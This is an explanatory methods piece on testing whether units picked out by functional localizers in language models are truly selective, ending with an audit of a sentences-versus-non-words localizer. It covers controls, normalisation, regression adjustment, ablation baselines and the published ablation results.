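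One way to combine the results is to give each unit the lowest of its t values from the separate comparisons, a method from brain imaging called the minimum statistic. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared it with pooling all the controls into one set. For two of their story sets, the share of units that both methods found was 0.50 and 0.66. Ablating either method's units had similar effects, but the units found with the minimum statistic were less reliable on held-out stimuli.

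Tsvilodub and colleagues ranked units by the absolute size of their lowest t value, so a unit with t values of 3 and −8 would get a score of 8 even though it responds more strongly to one of the controls than to the intact input. To find units that respond more strongly to the intact input than to any control, a researcher should keep only those whose lowest t value is positive.

Adding more controls makes the test stricter, but the best of many controls will sometimes do well by luck, which raises the chance that noise will exclude a real effect. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, Jia (2026) compared each language model's predictions of brain activity with those of the best-performing control. The controls included shuffled tokens, reversed context and random features. Improvements over simple baselines were widespread, but only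 67 of 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure met the stricter criterion. Two controls with clearly different faults are usually better than a long list of similar ones.

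## Checks on the activations

Even a well-chosen control differs from the intact input in ways unrelated to the capability. Six checks on the activations can help show how much of a unit list those differences explain. The first three reuse the original stimuli and take very little work, so it makes sense to run them first. The other three need new stimuli. Few researchers have tried these checks on a localizer, so most of the expected results below follow from calculation or from how transformers work.

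### Why shuffled labels and new stimuli are not enough

Researchers often test a localizer by repeatedly shuffling the labels on the intact and control stimuli and recomputing t each time. This shows how high t gets when the labels carry no information. With 131,072 independent units, the highest t in a typical shuffle would be about 4.5. A unit with a t of 8.9 passes easily, even if its t is high only because the control shrinks every activation by 15%. Passing shows that the two sets of stimuli differ in some way, but the difference may be that the control stimuli are unnatural.

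Testing the chosen units on held-out stimuli guards against a different error. Some units rank highly partly by luck, so the stimuli used to select them exaggerate their selectivity. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), an audit of 17 language models, found that the selectivity of single units in a representative model fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 on new items. Held-out testing doesn't control for the oddness of non-words, however, because new non-words are just as odd as the old ones.

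### Check 1: measure the shift

For every stimulus, researchers can record the average surprisal per token, the number of tokens per word, the norm of the residual stream at each layer, and the share of attention on the first token, with the last two taken at the position the localizer reads. Dividing each difference between conditions by its standard deviation makes the measures comparable. The differences between two sets of ordinary text, such as news and fiction, can serve as a reference for comparison.

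If these measures differ no more between the control and the intact input than between news and fiction, false selectivity is less likely. Real selectivity can occur with or without a shift in these measures. If the norm has shifted, the rescaling formula gives the t that the change of scale alone would produce for each unit. A unit whose observed t is close to that value shows no evidence of any other effect.

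Stimuli with similar token counts can still differ in how many words they contain. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every stimulus to at most 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. At two to four tokens per non-word, 12 tokens hold only three to six non-words, and the last may be incomplete. The final tokens are therefore worth checking separately, especially if the localizer reads activations there.

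Common function words such as "the" are also worth counting, because their number can affect some attention heads. An attention head turns its scores into weights by dividing them by their sum. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found that this sum was fairly stable across ordinary texts for six heads in the first block of GPT-2 Small. However, three of the heads favour common function words to varying degrees, so their sums depend on how many such words the text contains. Computer code gave unusual sums in two of them. A list of non-words has few or no function words, so it might do the same, though Gibson didn't test one.

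*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) shows how to do this check. Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models gives the two scripts entirely different tokens. Karne ran the same sentences in both scripts through five Gemma models and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation vector as a small number of active features, to find which features were active at the final token. The average Jaccard similarity between the sets of active features was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

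Karne then asked whether token counts could explain the overlap. The two versions of a sentence differed by only one or two tokens on average, and the correlation between this difference and the feature overlap was 0.055 (p = 0.188). Karne concludes that this rules out tokenization as an explanation.

Karne was right to measure the suspected confound and test whether it predicts the result, but this conclusion is too strong. The counts hardly varied, so the test was unlikely to detect a relationship even if one existed. Karne also used the signed difference, Cyrillic minus Latin. If overlap fell whenever the counts differed in either direction, the effects of positive and negative differences could cancel.

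The test may also have fewer independent data points than its p-value implies. A correlation of 0.055 gives a p-value of 0.188 only with about 570 data points. Karne had 30 sentence pairs and measured three or four layers in each model, so the analysis probably counted each pair many times. If only the 30 pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.41. The test also did not examine surprisal or norm.

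The main weakness of check 1 is that a summary measure can stay the same while most units change. Suppose one outlier dimension accounts for 90% of a vector's squared length, and the control shrinks every other coordinate by 15%. The norm falls by only 1.4%. Recording the median absolute activation as well would reveal the change. Neither measure would detect a change in the vector's direction that left its typical magnitudes unchanged.

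### Check 2: remove the scale

Researchers can rank the units again after dividing each activation vector by its norm, or use activations recorded after the next normalisation layer. With RMSNorm, both methods give the same t values, apart from a possible change of sign, because the layer's output for any one unit differs from plain division only by a constant factor, which cancels in t. With LayerNorm, the results can differ. A localizer that averages over tokens should normalise each token's vector before averaging, because an extreme first token could otherwise still dominate the average.

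If a unit was selected only because the control rescaled all the activations, its t-value should fall to about zero, while a unit with a real response should stay near its original rank. It is useful to report how many of the original top 1% of units remain in the new top 1%.

A shift in one outlier dimension can rescale all the other units, so it helps to repeat the calculation with the outliers left out of the norm. The repeated calculation shows how a unit changes relative to typical units. Activations recorded after the normalisation layer show what the next block receives.

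Normalising also leaves constant offsets in place, so changing the stimuli might help. Gibson found that, in the first block of GPT-2 Small, the divisor of the second normalisation layer varies little for a given current token and position. Ending both conditions with the same token at the same position might therefore prevent much of the difference in scale. This is less certain in deeper blocks, where the vector contains more information from the rest of the text.

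### Could the norm carry real information?

The length of an activation vector may be part of how the network represents its input. If meaningful text makes every activation 15% larger because the network does more with it, the increase is a real response to content, and normalising the activations removes it along with any artefact.

This is a fair objection, but the loss depends on how widely the response is spread across units. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, each with a magnitude of about 1 on the control, and the capability raises 41 of them to 10. The norm rises by 41%. After normalisation, those 41 units are still about seven times as large as on the control, so the localizer still finds them. The other 4,055 units didn't respond, but they look 29% smaller on the intact input, and those with positive means would seem to respond more to the control. Normalising therefore erases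 a response completely only if nearly all units change by the same factor.

It is also unclear how much the network uses the residual stream's norm, since the norm affects later blocks only indirectly. Wu and colleagues similarly caution that when an experiment adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, scaling the addition to the norm doesn't guarantee the same functional effect in every model.

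Dropping off the list after normalisation therefore does not by itself show that a unit is falsely selective. A control made of ordinary text can help explain the difference in norm. If stories about false beliefs produce larger norms than equally ordinary stories about outdated photographs, the norm probably reflects something about the content. If only odd text changes the norm, the text's unnaturalness is the more likely explanation.

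### Check 3: adjust for surprisal and norm

A regression can estimate how much of a unit's response remains after allowing for surprisal and norm. For stimulus $j$, let $a_j$ be the unit's activation, $S_j$ the average surprisal and $R_j$ the norm. Let $I_j$ be 1 for intact inputs and 0 for controls. The model is

$$a_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I_j + \beta_2 S_j + \beta_3 R_j + \varepsilon_j$$

$\beta_1$ is the difference between an intact and a control input with the same surprisal and norm. It should stay close to the raw difference if the selectivity is real, and be near zero if the selectivity comes from surprisal or norm.

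Nonsense controls and real sentences may have no surprisal values in common. Suppose the sentences range from 2 to 6 nats per token (surprisal in natural logarithms) and the non-word lists from 7 to 11. No sentence can be compared with a list of equal surprisal, so the regression has to extend a straight line across the gap.

The line can be badly wrong. For example, a unit's activation might be 1 whenever surprisal is below 6.5 nats and 0 whenever it is higher. Within each condition its activation is constant, so the estimated effect of surprisal is zero and the estimate of $\beta_1$ is 1, the whole raw difference. The adjustment would appear to confirm that the unit is selective for sentences, although its activation depends only on surprisal.

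Poor overlap also makes real effects harder to detect. If average surprisal is 4 nats for sentences and 9 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 within each condition, the condition explains 86% of the variance in surprisal. Including surprisal makes the standard error of $\beta_1$ about 2.7 times as large. The t-statistic for a real effect would fall from 5.5 to about 2.0, even if surprisal had no influence on the unit.

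The researcher should therefore first plot surprisal and norm for both conditions. If the conditions overlap, the researcher can run the regression on the shared range. If they don't, very unpredictable ordinary sentences could help fill the gap. Repeated lists of non-words could also help because they become easier to predict, although repetition may also change attention. If the gap remains, the researcher should report that the data don't allow an adjustment.

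Even with good overlap, the regression can miss a confound that isn't in the equation. It can also remove part of a real effect. A model that understands a sentence predicts its words better, so low surprisal is partly a result of the capability under study.

### Check 4: change the control

Repeat the localizer with a control that has different likely faults, and compare the two lists of units. Suppose each list contains $k$ of the network's $N$ units. If the lists are unrelated, the expected overlap is

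$$\frac{k^2}{N} = \frac{1{,}310^2}{131{,}072} \approx 13$$

About 13 of the 1,310 units would appear on both lists by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so an overlap above 25 would be rare.

An overlap above this figure proves little, because the calculation assumes that every unit is equally likely to be chosen. If both lists came entirely from the same four blocks, they would draw on only 16,384 units and share about 105 by chance. Two localizers could also select the same units because both favour units with steady activations.

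Even lists of units from two halves of the same materials differ, so 100% overlap is not a realistic maximum. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues used five sets of 200 pairs, the share of units on all five lists was between 21% and 84%. They also tested a set of 40 pairs from an earlier study. Its two halves shared fewer units with each other than the full set shared with lists from BLiMP, probably because each half had only 20 pairs. A small stimulus set can therefore produce a low overlap even when nothing is wrong with the control.

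The best baseline for the overlap between two controls' lists of units is the overlap each control gives between two halves of the data. If a non-word control has a split-half overlap of 80%, and its list shares 70% of its units with the list from an ordinary control, the choice of control hardly matters, as expected if the selectivity is real. If the selectivity is false, the lists from non-words and random characters should agree with each other much more than with a list from an ordinary control.

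Both controls may yield the same selective units only because they share a fault. If the controls remove different content, a difference between the selected units is hard to interpret. It also helps to correlate the t values of all units, because a top-1% cutoff would count a unit ranked 1,300th with one control and 1,320th with the other as a disagreement.

### Check 5: run a naturalness-only contrast

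A naturalness-only contrast measures the effect of oddness more directly. It compares ordinary prose with the same prose in odd spelling or casing, such as "tHe GlAsS iS oN tHe TaBlE." Both versions have the same content, so the capability part $C_i$ should be close to zero and any difference should come mainly from $U_i$. The researcher runs the localizer on the two versions and counts how many of the units it selects are also on the original list.

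The overlap should be near chance if the original units are truly selective for the capability, and large if they were listed because the control inputs were odd. For a single unit, the size of the difference is more informative than the unit's place on a list. If a unit's activation falls as much for odd casing as for non-words, there is little reason to think that it serves the capability.

The contrast is fair only if the model still understands the odd text. Asking it the same questions about both versions would test this. The odd text should also shift surprisal and norm about as much as the original control did. Changing the case of one word in ten probably wouldn't shift them enough for a low overlap to be informative.

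The word substitutions that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used come close to such a contrast, but they also alter meaning. They can also change naturalness more than "frequency-matched" suggests, because a replacement could differ from the original by one unit on the logarithmic Zipf scale and so be ten times rarer.

Some change in the active features is normal even when both forms of an input are ordinary. In Karne's experiment, two versions of a sentence that differed only in script had a similarity of 0.58, which means they shared about 73% of their active features if each had the same number. Paraphrases within one script had a slightly lower similarity, about 0.54.

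In a parallel case from image classification, *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) compared how three units in ResNet18 responded to photographs and to sketches of the same kinds of objects. One unit preferred animals in water, another ancient buildings and the third hourglasses. They mostly responded to similar things in the sketches, but their strongest responses were 61%, 87% and 82% as high as for photographs. A unit can evidently have a real preference and still respond less to unusual input, so a drop in this contrast doesn't prove that its selectivity is false.

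A strong response to unusual input doesn't prove the opposite either. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a network on coloured digits and then swapped the colours between digits, so that colour no longer indicated the right digit. A unit tuned to shape kept 71% of its top response, while two units tuned to colour still kept 91% and 84%.

The contrast can mislead when spelling itself carries information. Gibson identified a unit in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Spellings such as "favour" and "centre" push its activation one way, and "favor" and "center" push it the other. The fragments "recogn" and "emphas" also push it in the Commonwealth direction, presumably because the tokenizer splits "recognise" and "emphasise" but not their American spellings. Odd spelling could shift such a unit for reasons other than unnaturalness. Running separate contrasts for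 spelling and casing would help identify these cases.

### Check 6: corrupt the input in steps

A series of increasingly corrupted inputs can show whether a unit's response follows content or surprisal only if the two change separately, and in most series they change together. Replacing a quarter, then half, then all of the words in a sentence with non-words makes the text both less meaningful and less predictable. AlKhamissi and colleagues' four test conditions have the same problem, since scrambled sentences, Jabberwocky and scrambled non-words all probably have higher surprisal than ordinary sentences.

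Two series of inputs can separate the effect of content from the effect of strange text. The first removes content but keeps the text ordinary. In a story about a false belief, for example, the researcher could replace the sentences about what a character thinks, one at a time, with equally predictable sentences about events. The second keeps the content but makes the text stranger, perhaps by putting a quarter, half and then all of its words in odd casing.

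A unit that responds to beliefs should become less active along the first series and change little along the second. A unit that responds to oddness should do the reverse. If surprisal alone determines a unit's activation, its activations from both series should lie on the same curve when plotted against surprisal.

A decline along the second series doesn't show that surprisal is the cause, because odd casing also splits words into more tokens. The first series requires a capability that some ordinary text doesn't use, so it can't test selectivity for language as a whole. A capability may also fail suddenly at one step, so it is worth testing the model's answers at every step.

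### One unit through all six checks

In an invented example, a localizer compares 240 stories about false beliefs with 240 lists of non-words. One unit has a mean activation of 3.00 on the stories (standard deviation 0.50) and 2.40 on the lists (standard deviation 0.40). Its t-statistic is 14.5, so it ranks near the top.

| Check | Invented result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the shift | Surprisal is 4 nats per token for stories and 9 for lists. The norm is 15% smaller for lists. | Rescaling alone would lower the mean from 3.00 to 2.55, three quarters of the difference. |
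| 2. Remove the scale | The mean for lists rises to 2.82, and t falls to 4.0. | Most of the difference was in scale, but some remains. |
| 3. Adjust by regression | No story is above 6 nats, and no list is below 7. | The data don't allow an adjustment for surprisal. |
| 4. Change the control | The mean for stories about outdated photographs is 2.96, and t is 0.9. | The unit barely distinguishes beliefs from other ordinary content. |
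| 5. Naturalness-only contrast | The mean for belief stories in odd casing is 2.55, and t is about 10. The model still answers questions about them correctly. | Oddness lowers the response even when the content remains. |
| 6. Corrupt in steps | Removing beliefs lowers the mean only from 3.00 to 2.96. Increasingly odd casing gives 3.00, 2.85, 2.70 and 2.55. | The response follows surprisal, or something that changes with it. |

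The photograph stories can serve as the ordinary set $M$ from the earlier equation. The capability part is then $3.00 - 2.96 = 0.04$ and the unnaturalness part is $2.96 - 2.40 = 0.56$, or 93% of the original difference. The 95% confidence interval for the capability part is about −0.05 to 0.13, so the unit may respond slightly to beliefs. The comparison with non-words provides almost no evidence that it does.

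A researcher who ran only check 2 might have kept this unit, since a t of 4.0 still looks high. The comparison with photograph stories makes it hard to defend the claim that the unit is selective for beliefs. Other units on the list could give very different results, so the researcher would need to repeat the calculations for all of them and report how many still respond more strongly to belief stories than to the ordinary control.

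## Checks by ablation

If a network loses a capability when a researcher ablates the selected units, the capability depends on those units. This rules out one kind of false selectivity, in which the control shifts the activation of a unit that has no influence on the output. But the loss doesn't show that the units are specific to the capability, because a network that can no longer produce sensible text will fail a grammar test along with every other test.

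In an extreme example, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed the 1% of weights in several models that were important across languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on ordinary English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged models also became much worse at predicting people's brain responses to a story. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general damage could explain part of this, and that their comparison with random weights doesn't fully rule this out. They suggest varying how many weights are zeroed and comparing the results with other ablations that impair general prediction equally.

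Localizers with nonsense controls may be especially prone to this problem. If the control rescales all activations, the units with the highest ratio of mean $m$ to standard deviation $d$ top the list. Zeroing a unit moves it by its whole activation, which has a root mean square of $\sqrt{m^2 + d^2}$, although the unit normally varies by only about $d$. Zeroing therefore moves a unit with $m/d = 20$ by about 20 standard deviations, but a unit with $m/d = 0.5$ by only about 1.1. So the units most likely to be listed by mistake are also those that zeroing moves furthest from their normal range.

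Outlier dimensions are the worst case. If one coordinate accounts for 90% of a vector's squared length, zeroing it reduces the vector's root mean square to 32% of its former value. The next normalisation layer then makes every other coordinate about 3.2 times as large, which could impair almost any task.

### What to compare the damage with

A researcher can separate these explanations by ablating other sets of units of the same size, and by testing the network on other tasks.

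| Comparison | Explanation it rules out if the selected units do more damage to the capability | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Random units | Losing any units of that number is equally harmful | The selected units may have larger activations or be in more fragile layers |
| Units matched for layer, mean magnitude and variance | The damage comes from the units' layer or typical activation | The units may serve every task |
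| Units from a naturalness-only contrast | Units that respond to odd input are equally important | The units may serve every task |
| Units with t near zero | The localizer's ranking says nothing about importance | Selected units may simply be larger |
| The selected units, tested on an unrelated task | The damage is general | The tasks may differ in difficulty |

One random set is not enough, because its effect may be unusual by chance. Huang (2026) used 1,000 random sets in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random sets and 0.001 with 1,000.

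Matching for layer is important because some layers are more fragile than others. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that late layers were more sensitive, so zeroing random units there also did more damage. In early layers, matching can still give a poor baseline. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), when the selected attention heads were concentrated in the first block, ablating random heads from the same block had highly variable effects.

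Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used a design that someone testing a localizer could adapt. They asked models that process speech to judge whether a speaker describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. For each judgment, they selected the 0.5% of feed-forward neurons that activated more often for that judgment than for the other by the largest margin. They then zeroed these neurons and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

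Ablating seven of the 24 selected sets of neurons shifted the models' decisions significantly more than ablating random sets did. In the most striking case, zeroing the selected neurons reversed 88% of correct "healthy" judgments, against 16% for random neurons. For the eight sets with the largest effects, Zhao and colleagues also drew comparison sets matched for mean activation and how often the neurons were active. Six of the eight still had a significantly larger effect than their matched sets. Ablating the four strongest sets left the models' judgments of the speaker's gender unchanged, which is good evidence that the ablations didn't simply damage the models in general.

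However, a simple classifier trained on the activations of matched random neurons detected impairment about as well as one trained on the selected neurons. Many neurons evidently carried information about impairment, but only some had a large influence on the answer.

### Finding matched units for a localizer

To build a matched set, a researcher can find unselected units in the same block as each selected unit, with a similar mean absolute activation and variance, and choose one at random. Repeating the random choices gives many comparison sets.

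An outlier dimension may have no match in its block, in which case it makes sense to ablate it separately and test the rest of the list without it. A general shortage of matches is more informative. If hardly any unselected units have means and variances similar to those of the selected units, the list may reflect those properties more than the capability. Under a pure rescaling, t depends only on $m/d$, so the localizer selects either all the units with a given ratio or none of them.

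When activations can be negative, a rescaling puts units with means of $5d$ and $-5d$ at opposite ends of the ranking. Their activations are equally large in magnitude and equally steady, and there is no reason to expect one unit to matter more. Ablating either end should therefore do similar damage on average.

The selected list can include the same dimension once per block, so for a fairer comparison, the comparison set should also be made by drawing dimensions at random and repeating them in the same pattern. Zeroing a dimension in many successive blocks keeps it at zero, whereas zeroing it in one lets the next block write to it again. In a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 dimensions, a random 1% of units includes about 1,126 different dimensions, but a selected list of the same size could consist of about 45 dimensions, each repeated 29 times.

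The units found by the naturalness-only contrast may overlap with those found by the original contrast, so the researcher should also ablate the units unique to each. If ablating the units that respond only to oddness damages the capability as much as ablating those that respond only to the original contrast, the damage is poor evidence that the localizer identified the intended units.

### Testing an unrelated task

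Zeroing the components selected for a task can do far more damage than zeroing random ones, even if the selected components aren't specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks) most important for each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models. For most tasks, zeroing these components did more damage than zeroing the same number of random components of the same types.

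But zeroing the components chosen for another task was nearly as harmful. With one method of scoring importance, zeroing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's components. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were on all six lists. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of them an attention sink, which probably serves no particular task.

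When Li and Subramani selected individual feed-forward neurons instead, the gaps rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. The size of the components studied can therefore change the conclusion. However, zeroing the neurons chosen for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged.

Huang found a similar problem with attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The model had to copy the last word of a repeated four-word sequence. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effect on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Zeroing them lowered the log probability of the right word by an average of 0.41 nats per head, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect.

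The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Their effect was 0.14 nats larger on copying than on arithmetic, while the average difference for random heads was 0.01 (p = 0.078). In a larger repeat of the test, the difference was only 0.06 (p = 0.274). DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, did show specificity on the same test.

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure here because GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones, so its arithmetic accuracy couldn't fall. If ablation had reduced copying accuracy, the heads would have seemed specific to copying, however much they affected arithmetic. Log probability can still change in both tasks. An ablation check therefore works best with a continuous measure and an unrelated task that the intact network performs about as well as the main one.

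Huang also identified a programming error that is easy to miss. To remove one attention head, the software must zero its values before the attention step mixes the outputs of all the heads. Zeroing a slice of the mixed output instead removes parts of many heads. In GPT-2 Small, the effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

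### Zeroing or replacing with the mean

Setting a unit to its mean on ordinary text changes its value by a root mean square of only $d$. This removes the information in the unit's variation but keeps its usual level. If zeroing the unit destroys the capability but setting it to its mean doesn't, the network probably depends on that level, which need not carry information about the input. For large, steady units, setting them to their mean is therefore a better test than zeroing of whether their response to the input matters.

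The mean shouldn't come from the nonsense control, because that could give later blocks the off-distribution values the researcher is trying to avoid. It should also be computed separately for each token position where necessary. If a coordinate has a massive activation only at the first token, using its average over all tokens would disturb later tokens far more than zeroing it would.

Setting units to a mean value can be surprisingly harmful. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study of grammatical agreement, doing this to a random 1% of units caused over three times as much damage as zeroing them, so the selected units lost most of their advantage over random ones. A few units with massive activations might explain part of this. If 87 of a model's 131,072 units have them, a random 1% will include at least one about 58% of the time.

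Another option is to replace each neuron's activation with its value on a related input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used slightly altered versions of the same problem, for example changing one number in an addition so that a different answer became correct. This keeps each replacement value within the range that ordinary inputs produce, although the combination of values may still be unusual. Han and colleagues got similar results with zeroing and with means, and Li and Subramani also reached the same conclusions with either method. The choice therefore doesn't always matter, but running both zeroing and means is a sensible precaution.

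### Ordinary controls without clear specificity

An ordinary control removes one source of error, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected units have a specific causal role. Jamaa and colleagues used ordinary controls but still found that the top units were no more important than random ones. For this comparison, they drew 15 random sets for each model, from all blocks alike and without matching for magnitude. They also found that arithmetic units mattered more than theory-of-mind units for theory of mind (reasoning about other people's mental states) on all three benchmarks for that ability.

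One reason may be that the theory-of-mind localizer used only ten stories per condition, so a unit whose mean is half a standard deviation higher for belief stories has an expected t of about 1.1. The top 1% of t values from pure noise starts at about 2.6, so the localizer would miss most such units and select many irrelevant ones. The arithmetic localizer used 100 problems per condition, which raises the expected t for the same difference to about 3.5.

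Jamaa and colleagues also zeroed the 1% of units with the lowest t. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, this did significantly more damage than zeroing either the top units or random ones. A strongly negative t means that a unit responds more to the control, here easy arithmetic, so such units could well matter for mathematics. Jamaa and colleagues found the result unexpected because they regarded the lowest-ranked units as the least involved in the task. A test of units without selectivity would use those with t closest to zero.

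A difference in problem length could also have produced these results. The localizer averaged activations over all tokens, and the hard problems used larger numbers (100 to 200) than the easy ones (1 to 20). If the hard problems contained more tokens, the first token had less weight in their averages. A coordinate with a massive positive activation at the first token would then have a lower average for hard problems and fall to the bottom of the list, while one with a massive negative activation would rise to the top. Zeroing either could damage many tasks, which would explain both the harm from the lowest-ranked units and the effect of arithmetic units on theory of mind. Comparing token counts and looking for massive activations at both ends of the list would test this conjecture.

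Wu and colleagues ran into a different difficulty when they looked in 17 models for neurons specific to English or Chinese. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which estimates each neuron's influence on the model's predictions. They then zeroed the top neurons for each language and measured how much the loss rose on new sentences in both languages.

A double dissociation requires that Chinese neurons matter more for Chinese and English neurons more for English. The first condition held in all 17 models, but the second held in only five. The interaction, the sum of the two differences, was positive in all 17. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.8 more for Chinese than for English. Zeroing the English neurons raised it by 4.2 less for English than for Chinese, so the interaction was still positive.

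This pattern could arise if Chinese is more fragile in these models. Suppose that any ablation raises the Chinese loss by $b$ more than the English loss, and that ablating a language's own neurons raises its loss by an extra $s$. The two differences are then $s + b$ for the Chinese neurons and $s - b$ for the English neurons, and their sum is $2s$. For Llama-3.1-70B, this gives $s = 2.3$ and $b = 6.5$. Both sets of neurons would have some specificity, but the greater fragility of Chinese would hide it in the result for the English neurons. Two measurements can't test an account with two unknowns, so one would need to estimate $b$ separately by ablating matched random units.

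The result also depended on how the neurons were ranked. For nine models, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with neurons ranked by their difference in activation between languages, which is closer to what a localizer does. The Chinese half now held in only seven of the nine models, and the English half also held in seven. By these counts the asymmetry disappears, though Wu and colleagues describe it as reversing. Either way, how strongly a neuron responds to a language is evidently not the same as how much the model relies on it for that language.

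Wu and colleagues also tested neurons selective for concepts such as Paris. Their measured selectivity had shrunk on new items. Even with the most selective of these neurons, fixing one at a chosen value degraded the text instead of making the model write about the concept.

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, compared a damaged model with 278 people who had post-stroke aphasia, a language impairment. They added noise to weights in one layer of LLaVA 1.6, which processes images and text, and asked it to name pictures. They counted a person as matched if the model's responses were close enough to theirs in at least six of seven categories, such as correct answers and invented words. The model matched 162 people (58.3%) when a localizer chose the units to damage, and 165 (59.4%) when random subsets of the same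 size were damaged.

A good match to patient data is therefore no evidence that this localizer found the right units. But the comparison was not very sensitive. Yang and colleagues searched 4,000 combinations of layer, noise level and share of units for the best match to each person, so both methods had many chances to succeed. The share ranged from 10% to 100% of the layer. At 80%, a random subset would include about 80% of the localized units, and at 100% the two sets would be identical. Smaller sets that don't overlap would give a better test. The localizer also selected units that distinguished one picture from another, not units that responded more to naming than to a control task.

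### Evidence that units can be specific

Han and colleagues found much clearer specificity using pairs of ordinary inputs. They studied 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the greatest estimated influence on the answer and tested how important those neurons were for the other tasks.

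| Neurons selected for | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

General damage can't easily explain these differences, because ablating each set of neurons impaired its own domain most. The tasks were also about equally difficult for the intact models, whose average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in every domain. Social reasoning showed the smallest effect, so it may be harder to localise, but ablating its neurons still did about four times as much damage within the domain as outside it.

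Several differences in method could explain the contrast with Jamaa and colleagues' results. Han and colleagues used much more closely matched inputs, generally larger models, and neurons inside the feed-forward layers instead of units at the block outputs. They also multiplied each difference in activation by the gradient, which gives a low score to neurons that respond differently but have little influence on the answer. Ranking the same units by both t and estimated influence, with the same stimuli, would show how much of the contrast comes from the ranking method.

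## A worked audit: sentences against non-words in language models

The best-known localizer with a nonsense control comes from AlKhamissi and colleagues, who used it to argue that language models contain a language network, a small set of units that serves language much as certain areas of the brain do. Their published scores are detailed enough for some of the checks, and most of the others would need only a few more runs of the same models.

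### The localizer and the ablations

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for language units in 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Following the procedure from the first section, they recorded block outputs at the final token for 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve non-words, then ranked units by Welch's t. They cut every stimulus to at most 12 tokens. They probably used absolute values, since they describe the ranking as a comparison of "activation magnitude" and Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who adopted the method, used absolute values.

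In ten of the models, they ablated the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of units and, for comparison, three random sets of each size. They tested the models on SyntaxGym (syntax), BLiMP (minimal pairs) and GLUE (broader language understanding). The table gives the average of the three scores.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% ablated | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
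| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 74.8 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 69.6 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

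These figures are from the published paper and match those in AlKhamissi and colleagues' preprint of November 2024. In every model, ablating the selected units did more damage than ablating random sets did on average, so the localizer does find units that matter. But the effect of the smallest ablation varies widely between models. In Gemma-2B, 0.125% is only 46 units, and ablating them lowered the score by 24 points. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct both lost 163 units at this level, but the first model's score fell by 21 points and the second's by less than 2.

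Ablating units found with the non-word contrast also does more damage than ablating units found with ordinary controls. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the top 1% of units from their minimal pairs, accuracy on BLiMP fell by 12.7 points in Mistral-7B and 4.1 in GPT2-XL. Ablating the top 1% from the contrast between sentences and non-words lowered it by 21.6 and 8.5 points. This may be because the non-word contrast covers all of language while each minimal pair covers one rule, or because it selects units that are more harmful to remove.

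### Language lost or model broken

After the 1% ablation, four models scored between 49% and 54% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Either a loss of language alone or general damage to the model could produce these results.

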